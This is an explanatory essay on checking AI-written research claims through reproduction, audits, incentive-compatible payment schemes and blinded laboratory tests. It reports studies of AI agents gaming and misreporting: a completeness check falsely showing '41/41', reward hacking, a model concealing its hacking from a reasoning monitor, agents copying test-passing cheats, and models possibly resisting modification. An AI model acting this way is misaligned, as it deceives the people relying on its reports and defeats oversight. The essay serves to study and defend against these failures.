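# Incentive-compatible verification of AI research outputs: human reproduction, independent audit and replication across environments

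## What is being checked, and by whom

An AI research output is a claim that an AI system has produced wholly or mainly by itself, together with any supporting material, such as code, data, logs, a proof or a paper. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes AI scientific assistants, which help with tasks such as searching the literature or writing code under close human direction, from AI Scientists, which form hypotheses, design and run experiments, interpret the results and revise their hypotheses with some autonomy. Autonomous systems can already produce papers cheaply and quickly. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *AI for Auto-Research* that a system called The AI Scientist costs roughly $15 per paper and that another, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

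Somebody then has to decide whether to believe the papers. Science has long-standing ways of checking: a laboratory makes the compound and measures it, a colleague reruns the analysis or works through the argument, an outside examiner goes through the records, or another group tries the same idea on different material. These checks developed when authors were human, worked slowly and had reputations to lose. AI systems work fast, and their developers often train or select them to produce work that passes checks. Whether the old checks still work depends on what each one can detect and whether the people doing it have any reason to do it well.

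### A four-point gain

In an invented example, a company sets an AI agent to look for better ways of training a language model. After three days the agent reports that a new training method raises the model's accuracy on a test of 1,000 questions from 71 to 75 per cent. It submits a paper describing the method, along with the code and the logs of its runs. Another company, which is about to spend a large sum on training its own model, hires an outside research group to find out whether it should adopt the method.

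The agent and the company that runs it are the producer, the party that makes the claim. The research group is the checker, the party that tests it. The company with money at stake is the principal, which relies on the checker's verdict and will probably read little else. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often act on an agent's report without ever seeing the code, the logs or the intermediate files. With a human analyst, they could at least ask questions.

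### How the claim could be wrong

It may be that no run ever scored 75 per cent. A checker who searched the logs would then find no such run, and one who ran the code would get a different figure. Running the code again is a reproduction, which means obtaining the same result again from the same data, code or written argument. Invented numbers seem to be rarer than real numbers attached to the wrong claim. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims from agent-written papers by hand, and about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. In the example, 75 might be the score on a set of practice questions. A checker who finds the number in the logs therefore still has to establish which run it came from.

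The 75 per cent could also be real output from faulty code. Suppose the old and new models both answer 710 of the 1,000 questions correctly, but the new one leaves 53 blank, and the agent's scoring script drops blank answers before it divides. The new model then scores 710 out of 947, or 75 per cent. Rerunning the code returns the same wrong figure. To catch the error, somebody has to read the script, or write a new one from the description in the paper and compare the scores.

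Chance is harder to detect. Training starts from random numbers fixed by a "seed", and the same method scores differently with different seeds. Suppose the new method gives no improvement, so its true average is 71, and scores vary normally across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single run then reaches 75 about 2.3 per cent of the time. An agent that tries ten seeds and reports the best one has about a 21 per cent chance of reaching 75 (1 − 0.977¹⁰). Rerunning the reported seed gives 75 again, but most fresh seeds would not. Running fresh seeds is a small case of replication, which means testing the same claim with new data, materials, models or settings.

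A four-point margin is small enough for this to matter. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports a median published gain of 3.4 points in work on the automatic improvement of AI agents, and finds that typical differences between methods are too small for current evaluations to identify. More runs would help, but many may be needed. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, a few attempts were enough to pick out a good piece of work, but ranking one configuration above another took tens of runs.

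The test questions may also have leaked into the training. The agent may have downloaded a data set that happened to contain them, or adjusted its method fifty times while watching the test score. Rerunning with fresh seeds would not reveal this, because the model really does score 75 on those questions. A held-out test, which the producer can neither see nor optimise against, would help. So would an external audit, in which a party that did not produce the output examines it and the process behind it, including the training data and the agent's trace (the record of its commands, runs, intermediate results and discarded attempts).

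A leak that raises the score is one form of unintended optimisation, better known as reward hacking, which means achieving a score or result by exploiting the measure instead of doing what it stands for. Reward hacking does not always look like cheating. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that chooses among candidates by a single aggregate score. The top-scoring candidate may owe its lead to easy cases while doing worse on harder ones that matter, in which case the agent picks the worse candidate. A large gain does not rule out reward hacking either. *The Resolution Hypothesis* traces some gains of 10 to 40 points to evaluation shortcuts, in which the scoring rewards one behaviour across most of a benchmark's tasks.

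Finally, the four-point gain may be real but the explanation wrong. Perhaps the new method trains for a third longer than the old one, and the old one would also reach 75 with the same extra time. A control experiment would expose this, but somebody has to think of running it. Re-derivation, in which a person tries to reach the paper's conclusion from the explanation alone, can prompt the idea because the person gets stuck at the step that does not follow. The method may also work only for this model on these questions. Checking that requires replication in several environments, where an environment is the full setting of a test, including the data, model, code base, hardware and scoring rule. The paper also claims that the method is new, and a high score is not evidence of that. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) classified 252 solutions by AI research agents, and only three still counted as novel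 after manual review.

If the agent had proposed a battery material instead of a training method, a laboratory would also have had to make the material and measure its properties.

Some of these errors are easier to agree about than others. Checking whether the script returns 75 is a crisp task, meaning one with clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. Checking a proof can be even crisper, because a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a formally written argument, can do it mechanically. Judging what the four points imply for the next large training run is a fuzzy task, because the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) take this distinction from the researcher Jan Leike and add that some fuzzy tasks are easy, such as saying whether a photograph contains a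 bus. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, which they call hard to supervise. The principal in the example has asked a fuzzy question (should we use this?) and may well receive the answer to a crisp one instead.

### Output and process

Some of these checks examine what the agent handed in, and others examine how the agent produced it. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating AI safety research, calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader can examine the book itself or how it was written. Most real evaluation mixes the two. Among human colleagues, evaluators get much of the process evidence without extra effort, because they often have grounds to think that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right. Carlsmith argues that such evidence may be harder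 to get for AI systems, so evaluators would have to rely more on the output.

In the four-point example, the paper shows no sign of the nine discarded seeds, and the submitted code may not either, so only the trace would reveal them. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of the same kind. In that study, agents wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, nearly always in a direction proposed by one of the paper's own authors. One agent, running on Claude Fable 5, planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one. It then built its completeness check from the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The check returned "41/41" although four planned runs had never been scheduled, and nobody could have detected the omission from the check's output.

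Good answers can also come from poor reasoning. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined traces of agents working in eight scientific domains. In 68 per cent of the traces, the agent gathered evidence and then proceeded without using it. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open-weight model, all since overtaken, so the percentage may no longer hold. Whatever the current rate, a grader who sees only final answers cannot detect this fault and has little basis for trusting the same agent on a problem whose answer nobody knows.

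Judging the process requires a record of it, which developers do not always provide. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 autonomous research systems. Developers had released code for 83 per cent of them, but had released the seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38 per cent. Even a full trace does not guarantee that the result is correct, because an agent can work carefully and still be wrong.

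### Producing runs ahead of verifying

At present, AI agents produce research-like work more reliably than they verify it, which is a reason not to leave the checking to them. Kong and colleagues see this gap at every stage of research, from code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm to fluent manuscripts that conceal unsupported claims. In the trial by Lee and colleagues, nine agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. That count depends on the AI judge that did the grading, since a different judge that Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried on a sample of 30 passed twice as many. Lee and colleagues found more direct evidence on verification when they read 64 of the runs by hand. In 58 of them, the agent had treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or had accepted a result despite contrary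 evidence.

Detecting a fault does not ensure that an agent will fix it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the authors rejected both submissions. AI reviews that the agents collected while working had raised many of the same objections, and the agents had responded by adding caveats and carrying on. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, Owen and Bye (2026) set agents to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain.

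Mathematics offers some evidence the other way. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reports in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. An accompanying chart shows the share of preprints in which a counterexample forces a central claim to be reworked, which was 5.95 per cent of 656 papers from before August 2026 and 1.46 per cent of 137 papers from August and September. The later figure represents only two papers, so it is too early to conclude much from the drop. Still, a counterexample is very clear evidence, so it makes sense that AI checking would work first in mathematics.

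### Where incentives come in

All the errors in the four-point example can occur without dishonesty, but the three parties' interests affect how many get through. The producer gains when others accept the claim, whether or not it is true. The checker earns the same fee for an afternoon's skim as for two weeks of retraining models and reading code, provided the verdict looks the same. The principal sees only the verdict, so it cannot tell a careful check from a careless one.

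Ordinary peer review already has these weaknesses. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer can submit many machine-written papers, announce the acceptances and keep quiet about the rest. Outside evaluators face a different pressure, because they often need the producer's cooperation. When METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided access, and its communications and legal team had to approve the write-up before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of its post. Readers cannot rule out that OpenAI changed something, though the approval requirement does not show that it did.

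A procedure is incentive-compatible when each party does best for itself by working and reporting honestly. For a trained model, "incentive" means only whatever training and selection reward. Training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely, while selection keeps the outputs or models that scored well and discards the others. Neither process requires the model to want anything. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility of "scheming", where a model covertly pursues a hidden objective, and still conclude that optimising for human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

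Suppose a model writes 100 reports, of which 40 are sound, 45 contain an error that the checker can detect, and 15 contain an error that it cannot. The checker accepts 55. If the developer then trains the model until its output resembles those 55, about 73 of its next 100 reports will be sound, up from 40, and about 27 will contain the error that the checker cannot detect, up from 15. The checker will accept all 100.

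## Incentives for honest reporting and honest checking

The company behind the four-point gain can report what its agent typically finds, or it can overclaim, for instance by submitting the best of ten seeds as though it were the only run. Suppose an overclaim that the principal accepts earns the company G more than an honest report would. One that a checker catches costs it L, which might be a refund, a lost contract or a damaged reputation. The principal sends a random share p of all outputs to the checker, and a check exposes an overclaim with probability d. The checker therefore catches any given overclaim with probability pd. Compared with honesty, the overclaim brings in, on average,

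(1 − pd)G − pdL.

The expected gain from overclaiming is zero or negative when pd is at least G/(G + L). With G = 10 and L = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2. If a check exposes half of all overclaims, the principal has to check 40 per cent of outputs. If the penalty is only 10, the threshold rises to 0.5 and, at the same detection rate, the principal has to check everything. Many producers of AI papers face hardly any penalty, since they lose only a little time and the $15 or so they spent on the paper if it is rejected.

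Checking more outputs cannot make up for a check that is too likely to miss the fault. In this example, overclaiming is profitable when d is below 0.2, even if the checker sees every output. The value of d depends on the kind of overclaim. Rerunning the code exposes invented scores but not leaked test questions, so a penalty that deters invented scores can leave leaked questions as profitable as before. A check that sometimes fails honest work also weakens deterrence, because honest researchers are then penalised too. If it wrongly fails one honest report in ten and the penalty stays at 40, the principal has to check about 48 per cent of outputs instead of 40 per cent.

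### The verifier's dilemma

All this assumes that the checker examines the outputs. Let q be the share of outputs with a serious error, s the chance that a careful examination finds the error, B the bounty for finding one, and c the cost of the examination. Examining an output earns qsB on average, so it is worthwhile when qsB is at least c. With s = 0.5, B = 20 and c = 1, q has to be at least 0.1. If fewer than 10 per cent of outputs have a serious error, the checker does better to approve everything unread.

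Good checking therefore weakens the incentive to check. It deters overclaims, so errors become rare, the checker stops looking, and overclaiming becomes worthwhile again. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma, a name that comes from research on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind currencies such as Bitcoin, which many computers maintain without a central authority. Each computer is supposed to verify the entries that others add. But Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) explain in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* that nobody pays for this work, and that the time a computer spends on it puts it behind in the race to add the next entry. They attribute a disruption of the whole Bitcoin network in July 2015 to this dilemma.

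*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves that no payment scheme can sustain a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in which the producer is always honest and the checker always checks, if the checker reports only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes and checking costs something. In such an equilibrium, neither side could gain by changing only its own behaviour. But if the producer is always honest, the checker can correctly report "success" without checking. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) reaches the same result for verifying that somebody trained a model as claimed.

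The producer may keep overclaiming in some reports while the checker reads only some of them. Suppose every report reaches the checker, who decides whether to read it, and take the same numbers as before. The producer gains nothing from overclaiming if the checker reads 40 per cent of reports, and the checker gains nothing from reading more if 10 per cent of reports are overclaims. At these rates, the checker catches one overclaim in five, and the principal accepts the rest, which make up 8 per cent of all reports. Doubling the producer's penalty to 80 raises accepted overclaims to almost 9 per cent of reports, because the checker then needs to read only 22 per cent of reports to keep the producer from overclaiming more. The overclaiming rate stays at 10 per cent because it depends only on the checker's payoffs. To lower it, the principal has to make checking cheaper, more effective or better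 paid.

The dilemma is probably not the main problem for AI research outputs yet, because honest mistakes also count towards q and agents still make many of them. The dilemma will matter more as agents improve. A checker who has read 200 sound reports in a row has little reason to read the next one closely, even though the principal may be about to spend a large sum based on it.

### Planted errors

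If errors are too rare to keep checkers working, the principal can add some. Truebit, Teutsch and Reitwießner's system for hiring anonymous computers to carry out calculations, does this. It occasionally makes the computer that did a calculation submit a wrong answer, and it pays a jackpot to whoever reports it. Teutsch and Reitwießner decided against paying a fee for checking because anyone could collect it without looking. They also decided against offering a bounty for errors without this guaranteed supply, because nobody would look unless errors were likely.

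If the principal plants errors in a share f of outputs, and they are as hard to find as natural ones, checking pays when (q + f)sB is at least c. In the example, with no natural errors, the principal would have to plant an error in one output in ten. It could plant fewer and pay more for each one found. Truebit's rate is one in a thousand, which in the example would require a bounty of 2,000. The average payout per output stays the same because it has to cover the cost of checking. Planting errors less often makes the checker's income more irregular, and people may want extra pay for that. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that clients would have to pay 5 to 50 times the cost of the calculation to fund the checking, including a margin so that at least one checker looks at every task.

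Planting mistakes in research outputs takes further work, because somebody has to invent plausible ones, keep a secret record of them and withdraw each one before anyone relies on it. Truebit handles the withdrawal by making the hired computer prepare a correct answer alongside the wrong one, so the client still receives the correct one.

Planted errors stop working once checkers can recognise them. If the principal always plants an altered number in a results table, a checker can compare the tables with the logs in ten minutes, collect the bounties and never open the scoring script. Its measured detection rate would be high, but it would miss every error in the code. Truebit decides at random which answers will be wrong, and checkers learn the outcome only after they have committed to challenging an answer or letting it pass. When they make that choice, they see only a short digital fingerprint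 of the answer, so they cannot tell whether it is right without doing the calculation. The principal cannot hide errors in a research paper this way, so planted errors have to resemble the mistakes that the producer really makes, and the principal can deliberately plant only the kinds of mistake that someone already knows how to recognise.

A large jackpot might also tempt one checker to register under several names and claim several shares. Truebit therefore shrinks the total payout as the number of claimants grows. With three claimants, each receives a quarter of the jackpot. An attacker can exploit this rule by challenging a planted error a hundred times, which reduces the jackpot to almost nothing and drives honest checkers away, and then submitting a false answer. Teutsch and Reitwießner propose that checkers pick tasks at random, so that the attacker cannot predict which ones will go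 unexamined. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping the planted errors and jackpots. Several computers would solve each task, and a dispute procedure would begin whenever their answers differed.

### Two computers and a weak referee

That dispute procedure goes back to cryptography. In *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) describe refereed delegation of computation, in which a client whose computer is too weak to run a program hires two or more powerful computers that it does not trust. The client is sure to get the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) gives a version that works for any efficiently computable function and needs few rounds of questions.

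Suppose the program takes a million steps. Both computers run it and record the state of their memory after every step. If their final answers match, the client accepts the answer. If the answers differ, the records must first differ after some step, since both computers started from the same state. The client asks each computer for a fingerprint of its state after step 500,000. If the fingerprints match, the first difference is in the second half of the run; otherwise it is in the first half. The client repeats the question at the middle of the remaining steps until, after about 20 rounds, only one step is left. The client then runs that step itself to see which computer got it wrong.

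*Verde* (2025) applies the method to machine-learning programs. It could settle whether the company's script really returns 75 per cent on the submitted model, provided that honest runs match exactly. They may not, because different hardware may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Like any rerun, it would not reveal that the script drops blank answers, because it checks only whether the program was run correctly, not whether the program supports the claim. Debate between AI systems, a method for questions that people cannot judge unaided, is an attempt to extend the approach from programs to arguments.

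Refereed delegation fails if the two computers collude, however good the referee, because the client accepts a wrong answer when both return it. Teutsch and Reitwießner think it unrealistic to count on even one honest volunteer in an anonymous market, so Truebit takes a deposit from each side and makes the loser of a dispute pay. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, 2019) describes a mechanism in which two computers that each maximize their own earnings both report honestly, and the client never has to check their work.

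### Paying for forecasts

Refereed delegation needs a program to rerun. Often the principal wants a judgement instead, such as how likely the four-point gain is to hold up on its own model. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster earns most, on average, by stating the probability that it actually believes. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950, for weather forecasts. In one version, a checker who states a probability r that the gain will hold up receives 1 − (1 − r)² if it does and 1 − r² if it does not. If the checker really believes that the probability is b, its average payment is

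1 − b(1 − r)² − (1 − b)r².

The slope of this expression with respect to r is 2(b − r), so the average payment is highest when r equals b. A checker who believes the gain has a 70 per cent chance of holding up earns 0.79 on average by reporting 70 per cent and 0.70 by claiming certainty. Honest reporting earns more here because the payment uses squares. If the payment were r when the gain held up and 1 − r when it did not, the same checker would average 0.58 by reporting honestly and 0.70 by claiming certainty.

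The rule also rewards effort, but not always enough. A checker who knows only that a share q of claims are wrong can state 1 − q every time without reading anything. Finding out whether each claim is true raises the checker's average payment by q(1 − q), which is 0.09 when 10 per cent of claims are wrong and about 0.01 when 1 per cent are. The principal can multiply all the payments by a constant, but the constant must grow as errors become rarer, as the bounty did.

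A scoring rule also needs an outcome to score the forecast against, and the forecast must not affect that outcome. If the principal drops the method because the checker gave it a 20 per cent chance, nobody may run the test that would determine the payment. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists forecasts that alter their own outcomes among its open problems. The checker must also have no other stake in what it reports, since a side payment from the producer could easily outweigh the 0.09 advantage of honesty over exaggeration in this example.

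Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, scores each checker against another checker's report, so it can be used when the correct answer never becomes known. If one output in five has a subtle flaw, two checkers each independently find it 40 per cent of the time, and neither reports flaws that are not there, then a checker who finds the flaw sees a 40 per cent chance that the other found it too. For a checker who finds nothing, the chance that the other found a flaw is about 5 per cent. Paying the two simply for agreeing would be a mistake, because a checker who found the flaw would expect the other to report "sound" and would do best to report the same.

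Peer prediction instead treats each checker's report as a forecast of what the other checker will say. Reporting "flawed" counts as forecasting a 40 per cent chance that the other will say "flawed", and reporting "sound" counts as forecasting a 5 per cent chance of that. The principal then scores the forecast against the other checker's report using a proper scoring rule. With Brier's rule, a checker who found the flaw earns 0.76 on average by reporting it and 0.64 by hiding it.

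The principal has to know the underlying rates to set these payments, and each checker has to expect the other to be honest. If both agree to report "sound" without looking, each earns almost 1.00, compared with about 0.94 for honest work, and avoids the effort. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine peer prediction with planted errors whose rate everyone knows. A checker who reports without looking then cannot expect to profit, as long as the other checkers are honest. They also build in a margin against some collusion and somewhat mistaken beliefs about the rates.

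### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

These results concern idealised parties, but some evidence on real auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm that the plant chooses and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. This was often less than the required measurements would have cost, so some auditors were evidently not taking them.

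The researchers and the state regulator changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

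Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found 59 per cent of plants over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings lay just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance, and the new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and gave more truthful readings under the new ones, so the improvement did not come merely from better firms joining the scheme. The plants responded by cutting emissions. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network J-PAL, puts the fall at 28 per cent, with the dirtiest plants accounting for most of it. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software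 so that neither auditors nor officials choose who audits whom.

An auditor also produces claims, so the producer's condition applies to it too. Back-checks covered 20 per cent of readings, so pd is about 0.2 if a back-check exposes nearly every false reading. At that level, back-checks deter false reporting only if the penalty is at least four times the gain, and the scheme specified no penalty in its first year. The other changes reduced the gain. A plant that cannot choose its auditor, for instance, cannot reward a lenient one with more work. Duflo and colleagues also expected the parts to depend on one another, but they tested them only together, so they could not measure each part's effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, however, which suggests that the bonus helped. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39 per cent of particle readings still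 lay just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of back-checks.

Much of this could carry over to companies that produce AI research. A principal, or a group of them, could assign checkers at random, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat a sample of their work. The back-checks worked in Gujarat because auditors had access to the plants and two competent people who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. The same should be true of two people who rerun a scoring script. But competent checkers could disagree about whether a new training method will matter at larger scale, so a disagreement there would not show which checker had been careless.

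### Paying auditors when nothing is wrong

In *Both eyes open*, Bova (2024) models auditors who check whether AI companies develop their systems safely. An auditor that invests in good tools catches unsafe behaviour 60 per cent of the time but makes a loss of 1, while one that doesn't invest catches nothing and breaks even. The government cannot tell which auditors have invested, but the companies can. When the temptation to cut corners is moderate, companies behave safely if their auditor has invested and unsafely otherwise.

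Auditors then stop investing, however large the bounty for catching unsafe companies. The good auditor has no unsafe companies to catch and loses the 1 it invested, while the poor one misses them all and breaks even. Bova instead recommends "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every auditor a fee and takes it back if the auditor turns out to have missed unsafe behaviour. The good auditor keeps the fee and the poor one loses it, so any fee above 1 makes investment worthwhile. In simulations with a fee of 1.2, many auditors invested, though not all, and adding a bounty made the results worse.

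The government has to find out later what the auditors missed, which requires a good record of incidents. For research claims, failed replications could serve the same purpose. The model also depends heavily on companies being able to see how good their auditor is, because they behave less safely when they see that it is careless, and the auditor then loses its fee. If research producers cannot see how good their checker is, or do not react to it, a careless checker loses its fee only when an output contains an error that a careful checker would have found and that error later comes to light. Suppose that 2 per cent of outputs contain an error, a careful checker finds half of them, and half of the missed errors eventually surface. The fee would then have to be 200 times the cost of checking to make careful work worthwhile, which brings back the verifier's dilemma.

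### Penalties for a model

All these schemes assume a party that wants money and will keep wanting it. A company that runs AI agents fits, since it can put down a deposit or lose a contract. A model has nothing to forfeit, and although its developer can lower its reward during training, doing so changes the model itself. AISI notes that economists seldom study agents whose preferences the other party can change in response to their behaviour, and that a model that knows it is being trained may act to avoid being modified.

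Even without any such awareness, training against a check favours the errors that it misses, as with the 100 reports, and a heavier penalty is a poor remedy. With G = 10 and L = 40 as rewards and checks on 40 per cent of outputs, an overclaim that is exposed half the time when checked earns 0 on average, so training no longer favours it. An overclaim that is exposed only 5 per cent of the time when checked still earns 9. The developer would have to raise the penalty from 40 to 490 to remove that advantage, and an overclaim that the check never exposes would still earn 10.

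*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes such a shift towards concealment in earlier work by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor that could detect reward hacking on coding tasks by reading a model's written reasoning. When they added the monitor's verdict to the training reward and trained hard against it, the model kept hacking, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. A developer that wants to know how often its model overclaims therefore needs some checks whose results are not used in training.

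Such checks get harder to keep secret the more they are used. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) models an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter and a developer who trains for the tasks it expects to be tested on. A fixed, published test gives the developer no reason to improve at anything else. Drawing tasks at random from a private collection gives it a reason to improve more broadly, because it has to prepare for every task that might come up. But each round reveals some tasks. In the model, the upper bound on the resulting harm grows with m/(m + N), where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and N is the number that exist. With 1,000 tasks in existence and 50 revealed in each round, the bound reaches half its maximum after 20 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows this growth but makes the scores noisier. To restore the incentive, the evaluator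 has to keep discovering new kinds of task.

The assumption that checkers do not collude is also harder to defend when the checkers are AI systems. Two copies of one model may overlook the same flaw without communicating, and peer prediction would reward them both well for agreeing. AISI points out that AI systems might also share code or reasoning, which would let them make more credible promises to each other than people can. It considers what "independent" should mean for two models an unsolved question. Agents also sometimes cooperate without being told to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board. The agents involved had probably already been looking for ways to cheat, since others were unlikely to find the board.

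### What agents do after seeing a cheat

Vaid tested how a check's verdict on one agent affects other agents, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents therefore failed the test or reported it, while cheating agents made it pass.

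Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, labelled "accepted" if the code had passed the visible tests. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Cheating also rose without a teammate's example. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this.

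Rejecting the cheat deterred copying less than the payoff conditions would suggest. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 cheat out of 172, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another, 96 per cent of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68 per cent still copied it when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible. News of a colleague's punishment mainly deters people, but the record also showed these agents how to pass a test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid thinks the "accepted" label also acted as permission, since agents often cited it in their reasoning.

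The cheating carried over to new problems within the same conversation. When the record was empty, 70 per cent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had not. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. In these networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

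Models differed a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often such a cascade would start on its own in a research team. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout, so the cheating spread through what agents read, and a developer who tests each agent alone would miss it.

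Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82 per cent did if it was already marked as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests and making sure that warnings reach the team before acceptance. The results are also a reason to keep planted errors out of any record that producing agents can read, since an agent might copy the error before a checker reports it. No one has tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop others from copying it.

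## Independent laboratory validation

A checker can test an AI system's claim about cells or crystals on the cells or crystals themselves. Even if a developer trains the system until reviewers accept its papers, a useless drug still won't kill cancer cells. But people decide what to test, how to read the instruments and what to report, and the value of a laboratory test depends largely on how much freedom they have in those decisions.

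### A blinded test, step by step

Suppose an AI system proposes an existing drug as a treatment for leukaemia, and a company wants to know whether to invest in it. The company hires a laboratory with no ties to the system's developer.

First, the developer writes down its prediction, including the drug, the cells, the dose, the measurement and the threshold for success, and gives the company a dated copy. It might predict that a concentration of 100 nanomolar (nM) will kill at least half of the leukaemia cells and less than a tenth of healthy ones. Without this record, the developer could pick the most flattering comparison afterwards. If a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one comparison, and the laboratory tries three doses on four types of cell, it has a 46 per cent chance of passing at least one of the 12, assuming the comparisons are independent (1 − 0.95¹²).

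Someone other than the developer or the laboratory then fills identical vials and labels them with codes. One vial contains the drug. Others contain plain solvent, a drug that reliably kills these cells, and a few unrelated compounds. The solvent shows how many cells die without any drug. The reliable drug shows whether the test can detect an effect, and if it can't, a negative result means little. Putting the same drug in two vials under different codes shows how much the laboratory's readings vary.

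Technicians run the test without knowing what each vial contains or what the developer predicted. They have to decide whether to count a contaminated sample or repeat an odd reading, and people tend to question a disappointing result more than a welcome one. Blinding stops these decisions from favouring the drug, unless its colour or smell reveals it.

Finally, the laboratory sends the company its measurements for every vial before anyone reveals the codes. If the results went to the developer instead, the developer could withhold the failures.

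A flat fee gives the laboratory no reason to prefer either result. A bonus for a positive result would give it a reason to repeat the test until the drug passes, and a useless drug would have a 23 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The codes on the vials make a false positive harder to produce, because the laboratory does not know which vial contains the drug. If it exaggerates the effect of every vial, the solvent will seem to kill cells too.

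Blinding does not help if the developer chooses the laboratory. The developer could send the same vials to five honest laboratories and show the company only the best result, which again gives a useless drug a 23 per cent chance of appearing to work. It could also keep using a lenient laboratory, as polluting plants in Gujarat could with their auditors. The company should therefore choose the laboratory itself, and the written prediction should list every laboratory that will run the test.

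Some of the best-known tests of AI research outputs left out several of these steps.

### Drugs tested on cells

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, used it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked candidates to test, and three inhibited leukaemia cells. The team then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence that they worked against this disease. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, also inhibited leukaemia cells.

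The team also tested seven drug combinations on two lines of leukaemia cells. Five were synergistic in one line, meaning the drugs had a greater effect together than their separate effects would predict. Three were synergistic in the other line, and only two in both. In a separate project on liver scarring, experts chose three of the system's proposed targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue.

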